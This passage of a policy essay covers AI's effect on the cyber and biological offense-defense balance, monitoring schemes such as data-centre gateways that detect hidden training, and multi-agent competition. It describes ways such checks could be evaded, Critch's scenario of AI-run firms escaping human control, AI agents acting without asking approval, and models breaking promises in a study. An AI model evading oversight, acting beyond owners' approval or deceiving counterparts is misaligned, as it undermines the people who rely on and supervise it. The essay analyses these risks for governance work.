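Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so the extra disclosures could have done harm, but Mosk found no sign that they did. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the group's flaws a month within three months of publication. The share exploited within one month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, but Mosk calls that fall suggestive because attacks are rare and the group is small. Since the number of exploited flaws did not fall, the study does not show that Mythos prevented attacks. The extra flaws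 that defenders found were mostly ones that attackers were not using.

Project Glasswing is good evidence for giving defenders a head start. It is much weaker evidence for giving everyone the same AI, because attackers did not have Mythos, and an open-weight model that could build attacks nearly as well appeared only towards the end of the period. Mosk expects the outcome to depend on the relative abilities of the two sides once attackers catch up.

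*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI systems in both roles. The study used five pieces of software with flaws that had no published solutions, so the systems could not recall the answers. Each system tried to exploit a flaw and, separately, to repair it while keeping the software usable. Across seven systems, the average repair score was higher than the average attack score in two of the five cases and lower in three. In two of those three, every system scored zero for repair. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 out of 1 for attack and 0.32 for repair.

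Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The third system did slightly better at repair than at exploitation, though the difference could be chance. In cryptographic tasks, repair succeeded more often than exploitation. The researchers chose software they knew well and scored exploitation and repair by different standards, so their results do not show how often attackers would win in general.

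Many repairs were also incomplete. Heldt and colleagues found that in 92 of 524 tests, about one in six, another attack worked after a defender had stopped the first one. A company that uses AI to fix its software therefore needs to test each fix by attacking it before relying on it.

Slow discovery or slow repair of flaws can hold defenders back. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that draws more attackers the longer it stays open. In this model, even much better repair is not enough if attackers multiply faster than defenders can discover flaws. Mosk's data suggest that repair may now be the slower step at the Glasswing companies. The companies found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Mosk estimates that access to Mythos led to only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

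Defenders can also stop an intruder who has already found a way in. Suppose a network has five independent layers of protection and each stops 90 per cent of attacks. One attack in 100,000 gets through all five. If AI let criminals launch ten times as many attacks, one more layer would cancel the increase. But if AI made the attacks better, so that each layer stopped only 80 per cent, about one attack in 3,000 would get through, and the network would need eight layers to be at least as safe as before. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly finds that the chance of a breach depends more on how fast attackers move relative to defenders than on how many attacks there are. Defenders can slow attackers down by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account after suspicious behaviour. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off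 alarms.

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought that attacks by the AI models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, so defenders should not count on attacks staying easy to detect.

On this evidence, neither side has a general advantage in cybersecurity. Organisations that find their security flaws early, fix them properly and get the fixes to users can become safer, and the rest will probably become less safe. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to work out which side the balance favours, since the goal either way is to move it towards defence. That is sensible advice for security engineers, but someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs to know how far the balance has moved.

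### Why biology may be different

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and it usually protects against one disease.

AI already helps beginners answer difficult questions about biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who could use AI with others who had only the internet. Average accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it. The scores without and with AI were 5.1 and 27.7 per cent on a virology test, and 10.4 and 41.3 per cent on a test about human pathogens. Beginners with AI often approached or exceeded the accuracy of human experts.

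These tasks were done on a computer, and someone who can answer a question about an experiment may be unable to carry it out, because laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such hands-on studies as rare and mostly very small or short. It presents a much larger randomised trial in which beginners attempted five laboratory tasks on their own. Such trials are a far better guide to the danger than written tests, but they take so long that their findings always apply to older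 models. They also test beginners, whereas a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more from AI, or might hardly need it.

Less is known about how much AI helps defenders in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

The difference between software and biology explains much of the July 2026 dispute over whether wide access favours defenders. The open letter that Microsoft published mentions no attackers other than hackers and does not discuss biological weapons. In his reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei used pandemic viruses as his main example. Both could be right about their own examples. The letter's reasoning is sound for much of software, but it does not support releasing a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

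An older debate about secrecy supports this division. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers have a reason to fix them once they are known. An army has little to gain from publishing a map of its minefields, since outsiders can do little to improve them. Instructions for making a pathogen seem closer to the map, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way programmers fix software.

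Defenders in biology still have options that do not depend on keeping AI from everyone, because an attacker needs physical materials as well as knowledge. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own machines that make it. As with hosted access to AI, researchers could still get what they need, but the company could refuse a dangerous order. He also suggests background checks for people who work in certain laboratories.

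Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later research, but their conditions help explain what a good biological defence would look like. Vaccines cover one threat at a time, so an attacker can switch to another. Clean air protects people against almost any airborne disease, including those caused by new viruses. If enough buildings had it, defenders would come much closer to covering every point, at least for airborne diseases. Buterin's filters may therefore do more against an unknown virus than faster vaccine design, even though they require no advanced AI.

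### Does whoever strikes first win?

AI that can invent new weapons and improve itself creates a harder problem. If alignment works well enough for each such AI to obey its owner, and nobody has stopped other people from getting one, an owner could tell their AI to hide, improve itself and develop a weapon that nobody else can defend against. Every owner knows that the others could do this. None can be sure of surviving an attack, so each has a reason to attack first.

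In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Everyone would do better if all held back, but there is only one round, because a player who is betrayed never gets another turn. Suppose, as an illustration, that each owner has a 1 per cent chance per year of striking, and that a strike destroys all the others. An owner who waits has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year with one rival, and about a 37 per cent chance with 100. If striking first would succeed half the time, waiting is safer with one rival, but striking is safer with 100. Even with one rival, an owner who keeps waiting has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving 69 years.

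If this argument is right, no balance of power among many owners of such AI can last, and the most ruthless owner is likely to win. Earlier balances of power are weak evidence against it, because rulers needed the people they governed and new weapons took years to develop. The argument applies only to AI that could threaten civilisation, so someone who accepts it can still think that sharing today's models widely makes the world safer.

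Plans to give everyone AI that is good but weaker than the leader's face a dilemma. A leader able to stop all the others from building terrible weapons could probably overrule them on everything else, but if the leader can't stop them, one of them may build such a weapon. Weaker AI might still help people make oppression difficult, as armed civilians can hamper an army they could not defeat. Such resistance would be less of an obstacle to a ruler whose soldiers were machines.

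One reply to this argument is that if attacking first were so effective, the first responsible government with such an AI could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building one. If that were too difficult, an attacker would struggle to defeat everyone too. This is a fair point, but the two cases differ somewhat because an attack might succeed only by killing an enormous number of people, which a responsible government would hesitate to do but a ruthless one might not.

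Deterrence is another way to prevent attacks. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several rival states have them. Bostrom describes how the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had weapons, particularly on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack. Before that, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation. So a new weapon need not undermine deterrence if its victims can still retaliate. Owners of advanced AI could hide copies in many places to keep that ability, and their allies could retaliate as well.

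Deterring attacks by threatening retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which might be difficult with a virus or a cyberattack. The threat also does not frighten people who are willing to die. Deterrence could therefore keep the peace among a handful of states with powerful AI, but it offers much less protection when 100 million individuals have such AI.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack then requires very large armies. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and less destructive. Even a quick war would be catastrophic, though, if the weapon killed most people. If the model is right,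 defensive acceleration that started from a large offensive advantage could make states worse off before it made them better off.

Defenders might instead rely on having better AI. Law-abiding companies and governments own most of the world's compute, so they could run far more AI researchers than a secret group, and might discover a new weapon and a defence against it first. This works best where attack and defence require similar abilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker model. The defenders' advantage would also disappear in any field where AI stopped improving and the attackers caught up.

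It is also doubtful that most fields favour attack. Biology is the clearest candidate for one that does. The evidence on hacking is mixed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe give reasons to expect that more capable tools will eventually help defenders find nearly every flaw. However, an attacker can choose the field, and needs only one in which defence fails. The earlier calculation, in which 100 new kinds of weapon each had a 1 per cent chance of defeating every defence, shows how a world that can defend itself against almost every weapon could still be in danger. The danger would depend heavily on how quickly such weapons appeared, which nobody can estimate yet.

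Physical limits seem the best reason to doubt that a secret project could suddenly defeat everyone else. An AI can design a weapon without anybody noticing, but someone has to obtain the materials, build it and test it. An AI that improves itself needs chips and electricity, and a hidden group would have far less of both than its rivals. These limits are strong for nuclear weapons, weak for malicious software and in between for biological weapons. They may weaken over time, as better factories make more in less space and better training methods get more from each chip. The limits give defenders time, which helps only if someone can see who is buying the materials or running the chips and can act before the weapon is ready.

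## How much monitoring a distributed order would need

One argument against giving everyone very powerful AI starts from the fact that defenders can use the time it takes to build a weapon only if somebody notices the project. It assumes that at least one kind of attack has no defence once it has begun, and that a person with an AI could prepare it alone. Punishment will not deter people who are willing to die, so someone has to discover every attempt beforehand. Since nobody knows who will make one, this requires monitoring everybody, and in more detail as dangerous projects come to need less space. An organisation that can see into every workshop and stop whatever it finds there can also find its critics, so distributing AI would have created the central power it was meant to prevent.

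The argument concerns AI that can invent new weapons. Sharing weaker models requires much less monitoring. The argument can fail if every route to the weapon passes through a few places, because watching those may be enough. It can also fail if the watcher learns very little, because monitoring may then give the watcher little power.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom (2019) imagines an extreme form of such monitoring, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and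 cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and that savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it. Encryption would not protect anyone's messages, because the cameras would capture their screens. Every country would have to take part, since an engineered virus could spread from any state that refused.

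Even this might not be reliable enough. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is plotting mass murder, and the tags detect 99 per cent of them but wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. The police would have about 8 million innocent suspects, roughly 1,000 for every real plotter, and would still miss 80 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. If AI also replaced the officers, no human would be left to refuse a government's order to look for dissidents instead of murderers.

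Bostrom does not say whether the world should build such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. But he points out that a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while the system would take years to build. A state could therefore build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that even a mostly unused system, which the next government would inherit, might make oppression more likely.

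In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin cites the tags as an extreme example of the central control he distrusts. A government could use them to monitor citizens closely while exempting its own military laboratories. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance does not stop states from attacking one another and might make such conflicts worse.

### Lighter measures

The lightest measure is liability, which requires no advance monitoring because those responsible for harm pay after it happens. Buterin would put liability mainly on users, because they decide how to use an AI. He thinks this would encourage companies to build AI that follows its user's intentions closely, and would give them less reason to spy on customers or keep models closed. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that host and develop AI liable.

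His proposal would make the owners of hacked equipment liable along with the hacker. Owners are easier to find than an anonymous hacker and usually have more money, but the rule would be harsh on a hospital that could not have prevented the break-in. Holding owners liable only if they neglected reasonable precautions would be fairer, though it would give them less reason to do more than the minimum.

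Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion than one costing $10 billion. Buterin accepts that militaries are beyond the reach of such lawsuits.

Screening at physical bottlenecks can stop an attack before it starts, and it affects only people who buy certain things. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check that the customer works for a real laboratory, without knowing what she asked her AI. But it may miss a pathogen unlike any known one, or an order that someone has split among several companies. Screening also fails if people have machines at home that make DNA, and Bostrom advises thinking twice before helping to develop such machines faster. For weapons made from common materials,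 such as the glass, metal and batteries in his imaginary home-made bomb, there may be no bottleneck.

Overseeing large training runs means monitoring companies rather than the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For example, inspectors could require developers to test, before a wide release, whether a new model helps people build weapons. The inspectors would not notice someone misusing an existing model.

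Inspectors would also need to watch smaller projects over time. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 in four years. Buterin makes a similar point about a Californian bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Inspectors would have to visit more and smaller sites, or accept that the rules only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

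Providers of hosted AI can also check a customer's identity before unlocking a risky ability, as Anthropic does when it invites organisations to use Mythos 5. These checks keep out people with no plausible need for the ability, and help the police identify the customer if something goes wrong. They do not stop a malicious employee of an approved organisation, or a thief with a stolen password.

Logging intrudes on far more people, because it also covers ordinary use. A plotter may ask hundreds of questions that look harmless one at a time, and a provider can recognise the pattern only if it keeps a record. That record also includes what other users wrote about their illnesses and political plans. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that if an AI company can connect chats to a person, the authorities can force the company to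 disclose them. Deleting logs after 30 days limits this danger, but the provider may then miss a plot that takes months.

These measures could work well together. If four independent checks each caught 70 per cent of plotters, fewer than 1 per cent would get past all four, which is about as good as the tags in the earlier example. But plotters who ran a downloaded model on their own computers would avoid the identity checks and the logs, and 9 per cent of them would get past the two remaining checks. They might become visible only when they ordered DNA or rented many chips. If the attack needed only the model and an internet connection, society would have to rely on its cyber defences, monitor home computers, or keep the weights of such a model private.

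### Inspecting without seeing everything

Some researchers hope to let an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce agreed limits on who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. A driving licence works less well, because a barman who needs to know only whether a customer is old enough also sees everything else on the card.

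A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. Anna says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers he is convinced, but he still does not know which ball is red.

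Computers can produce such proofs about AI models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who publishes a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. An auditor chooses the test questions only afterwards, so the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The developer then proves what score that model achieves. In tests covering the main parts of the calculation, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

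Proving how a developer trained a large model is much harder, and Liang and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive. Proofs about small adjustments to an existing model are more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes about 17 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take almost two days.

A developer can produce a valid proof about one model while secretly training another. To rule that out, an inspector has to account for everything the developer's computers do.

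### Checking a data centre for forbidden training

Suppose two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size, and one of them says that one of its data centres only runs a chatbot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes installing a gateway on every cable between such a data centre and the outside world. The other state could then check the claim in four steps.

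1. The operator declares which jobs its computers run. Both sides make sure that data can enter and leave only through the gateway.
2. For each record that passes through, the gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record but does not show what the record contains. The inspector receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching records to a separate secure facility, which checks the fingerprints and repeats the declared computations.
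4. The inspector learns whether the results match and comply with the agreement, but never sees the customers' questions or the model's weights.

If the operator has falsified a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, even if there are billions of records. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance drops to 27 per cent, and the inspector needs about 32,000 checks to bring it back to 96 per cent.

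Passing these checks would not quite prove that nobody had trained a forbidden model. The gateway makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it does not prevent the work itself. The operator could use the model inside the building, or someone could carry it out on a portable drive. So inspectors would also want to measure what the chips are doing. In a laboratory test on a single chip, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) detected all 188 episodes of hidden training by measuring electric current. It also found that an operator who tampered with the reference recording could defeat the method without raising an alarm. Power meters can also give false alarms, because other work with the same rhythm looks like training (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). No device in a known data centre can reveal a secret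 data centre elsewhere.

Hashes are in everyday use, while current sensors and proofs about finished models have worked in limited tests. The gateway is only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Someone also has to build the secure facility and find a way to repeat large AI computations exactly. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that states could probably evade the technical checks until there was substantial progress. They expected whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to provide some assurance sooner.

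For large data centres, this is a promising answer to the claim that monitoring must create a new central power. The inspector would learn whether the operator had kept the agreement, but almost nothing that would help control the chatbot's users.

The same approach is much more dangerous for individuals. A laptop could in principle report only whether its owner was designing a weapon, which would reveal far less than a freedom tag. But whoever chose that question could change it to whether she was organising a protest. Trask and colleagues warn that people who design such systems may have very different ideals from those who have to use them. Requiring several keyholders to approve each new question would help, as long as they were independent of one another.

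### Finding the responsible person

In August 2026 Ball proposed a principle he calls "bounded legibility", which depends on what an AI does rather than on what its user types. Under this principle, if an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, others should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. People should remain free to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

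Number plates similarly let the police find a car's owner after an accident without following every driver. They also show how such a system can grow, because cameras can now read the plates and record where people drive.

Ball does not describe how this would work. An AI agent ordering dangerous chemicals might have to present a credential showing that a registered person is responsible for it. A zero-knowledge proof could show the seller that the credential was valid without revealing whose it was. Several keyholders could keep the person's name secret and release it only under a court order.

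Ordinary use could stay anonymous even when people pay for it. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a system in which customers pay a deposit and then make requests that the provider cannot link to one another. Each use of a credit reveals one point on a line that encodes the customer's secret key, as in Shamir's secret sharing, so a customer who spends the same credit twice reveals the key and can lose the deposit. The provider could also destroy a second deposit if a request broke its rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon. A former Hugging Face engineer, replying to *ZK API Usage Credits*, points out that the length and timing of the AI's answers could still help a provider group one person's requests.

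Traceability would make liability more useful, since a victim cannot sue someone she cannot identify. But a criminal who runs a downloaded model will not give it a credential, so sellers of chemicals and operators of machinery would have to refuse high-stakes requests that came without one. Traceability would do little to stop a hacker, who can take over equipment without making a request. Buterin's proposal to hold the owners of hacked equipment liable would at least give them a reason to secure it.

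### Who decides what is high-stakes?

On a broad reading, Ball's principle would require people to identify themselves constantly, because almost every purchase affects somebody's property. A narrow reading might not cover an AI that helped to plan a coup, because the plan might not hurt anyone until it succeeds. Ball does not say who would choose between these readings.

AI companies know their models best, but they have a reason to classify profitable uses as ordinary. A government could extend the high-stakes list to its opponents' activities, and a dictatorship might well include planning a protest. Governments may also resist limits on their own monitoring. Ball told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the Pentagon contract behind Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration had restricted mass domestic surveillance since 2024.

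The list would also need frequent changes. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes an urgent effort to fix software flaws found by AI, and expects other abilities useful for both defense and attack to follow soon. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law could not keep up, but an agency that could add anything overnight would have a great deal of power.

In one workable compromise, the legislature would define which harms count, such as mass deaths or irreversible damage, and an agency could add specific activities for three months at a time. Each addition would lapse unless the legislature renewed it, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. The agency could still abuse its three months, but somebody has to be able to act before the legislature votes if a dangerous discovery comes with only days of warning.

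## Competition among many AI users with no one in charge

Ball's principle would make somebody answerable for each high-stakes action. It would not help if the harm came from millions of ordinary, legal decisions, each made by an AI that did what its owner wanted. People could lose control of their society through such decisions even if nobody seized it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could push people to hand decisions over to AI. A firm that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one whose managers check everything, so the careful firm has to copy its rival or lose business. States face the same pressure from other states, and individuals face it from everyone they compete with for jobs and customers. This resembles the race between AI developers, but it affects everyone who uses AI.

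### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this connection between what people want and what firms sell to weaken if AI does the work. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire soon, which would speed up the change.

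People might still become richer for a while. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that served people's own wants fell from 100% to 20%, people would have twice as much as before. But the other 80% would consist of automated firms buying from one another, and those firms might outbid households for land and energy.

Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on, so an idea that badly harmed the community that held it tended to disappear along with that community. If AI systems also write, choose and spread most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without human followers, and AI could test thousands of versions to find the most addictive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, the volatile persona called Sydney that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Sydney became famous online and so entered the training data of later models. A few lines of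 text could then make models from other companies behave the same way.

States would lose their reasons to please taxpayers and soldiers, much as Drago and Laine predict. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI drafts statutes, advises the politicians who vote on them and helps judges interpret them, the law may become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI. Elections would continue, but voters and even ministers might understand little of what they were deciding.

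A healthy state may fail to correct a bad economy, and a healthy culture may fail to correct a bad state, because influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government restricts manipulative AI content, it gains influence over what voters believe.

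### A chain of production without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which this kind of competition ends in human extinction. Software companies begin to sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it heavily outperform the others, which then adopt it too. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they soon need nothing from outside their network. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement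 packages.

Goods are now plentiful and very cheap, so regulators who must show harm to consumers have no case. In one version of the story, some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then do the same or decline. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By then, governments could close the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

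Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks automating themselves instead of falling out of use. The ending is the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step in automation. Repairing or shutting down a single company would therefore change little.

However, Critch's story is not a clear case of AI that obeys its owners, because the companies in it pursue opaque goals left over from the training of the early software. If every company's AI obeyed the shareholders, it should protect the air they need, and an AI chief executive would warn the board long before the danger became fatal.

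The story could work without that flaw if each board told its AI to stop asking for approval, because waiting for approval loses contracts. Every board might prefer that they all keep these checks, but any board that kept them alone would lose business to the others. Each AI would still obey its board, but the board would learn of important choices only after the AI had made them.

How far this goes depends on how much the checks slow a firm's growth. Suppose careful and careless firms start with equal shares of the economy. If the careless firms grow by 20 per cent a year and the careful ones by 10, the careful firms' share falls to 15 per cent after 20 years and about 1 per cent after 50. If checks only reduce growth from 20 per cent to 19, the careful firms still have nearly 40 per cent after 50 years. Feeding and housing everyone would take a tiny part of the output of such a rich economy,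 so kindness alone need not put a firm out of business. Slowing decisions down until people can understand them might put a firm at a much greater disadvantage.

### What owners and voters could still do

While all this happened, people would still own companies, vote and pass laws. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak (2026), who works on AI safety, argues that markets need not drive people to cede control to AI. He reasons that an economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that legislators and institutions can choose how much efficiency to give up for safety and autonomy. Child labor laws are a precedent. Factories once gained by employing children, until laws that applied to all of them ended that form of competition.

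Such laws seem to offer better protection than ownership alone. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders who do not understand what their companies are doing could similarly lose influence, even as their dividends rise.

AI could also help people use their rights. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer could have an agent read her lease, find other tenants with the same complaint and write to the landlord. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with automated competitors.

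### Agents that bargain for everyone

Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) bases a political vision on personal AI agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and the neighbours could reach a private deal that suited both if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result usually costs more than the deal is worth. Krier thinks AI agents could reduce that cost to pennies.

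Suppose a delivery company would save $4 by sending a lorry down a street where a child has asthma. If the residents' AI agents together ask for $6, the company sends the lorry another way. If they ask for $3, the company pays and both sides gain. Nobody would hire a lawyer to negotiate over such sums, so today the choice is usually between a ban and no rule at all.

AI agents representing 10,000 people living near a factory could also agree almost instantly on a joint price for extra pollution. To stop one homeowner from blocking a building project to demand an excessive payment, neighbours could form a club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and the developer would receive a single offer. Anyone who regularly named absurd prices would pay a tax on the amount they claimed.

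Easier bargaining might help the boards that want to keep their checks but would lose too much by doing so alone, if competition law allowed them to make a deal. But agreements among several parties can be unstable. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an example in which someone can always propose a new deal that breaks up the existing one. For instance, suppose any two of three firms can earn $100 by working together. If A and B split the money equally, C can offer B $60 and keep $40. A can then offer C $50, and the bargaining never ends. Coase did not think such examples undermined his practical point. Speed alone would not end the process, though fast agents might agree on rules for ending it.

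Unequal wealth is a more serious problem. Residents of a poor street might accept $1 for the fumes because they need the money, so the lorries would go there. Who holds the right at the start also matters, since residents without a right to clean air would have to pay the lorry to stay away. Krier acknowledges both points. He would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, give people equal votes on some community matters, and provide poorer people with vouchers for agents or computing power. These measures would help, but they leave the most important questions to the political institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

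Some people would also have better agents than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold real goods for employees at the company's San Francisco office for a week. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 people took part and that the deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. On average, sellers with the stronger model, Opus, got $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are more than a tenth of the average price, yet people with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were at a disadvantage. Krier expects users to identify and abandon bad agents quickly, which is unlikely if they cannot tell that they have one. The trial was small, and colleagues trading in an office have less reason to exploit one another than strangers do.

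AI agents can also negotiate poorly against people. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites studies in which people exploited AI agents through persistence and adversarial prompts, and in which the agents conceded where a human would have held out.

Easier communication does not always help. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that AI lets job applicants send huge numbers of customised CVs, which makes it harder for employers to find the people who really want the job.

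Finally, somebody has to make the lorry's owner pay. Krier gives this task to the state, which would also ban things that no price can make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. He admits that nobody can enforce a contract against the state. He hopes that public records of deals and automatic audits would make it politically damaging for a government to break its word, but the damage would be small for a government that no longer needed its citizens.

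### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can share resources and keep agreements. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, which announces a live trial, notes that most of these experiments take place in artificial settings.

In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, several agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without communication. The pool starts with up to 100 units. In each of 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. If fewer than 5 units are left, the pool collapses. Five agents who take 10 units each can continue indefinitely, because the remaining 50 always grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the pool falls to 80, then to 40, and is empty in the third round. The group then ends with 160 units in total,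 compared with the 600 it would have collected over 12 rounds by taking 10 each.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim study preserved the shared resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Better reasoning may not be enough, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments with similar dilemmas in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

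Promises that nobody enforces seem to have little effect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without hurting the group, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.4 per cent when its gain would come at the group's expense. The rate of broken promises ranged from 29 per cent for one small model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the researchers wrote the promises and told the models to maximise their own payout, so models might treat promises they made themselves differently.

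Binding agreements worked much better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version of that game, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other 2 points, a player who cooperates gets 2 points in every case, and a player who defects gets 1.

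The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They compared contracts with other arrangements, such as a mediator that acts for players who delegate their choice to it. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most points. In the table, 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates.

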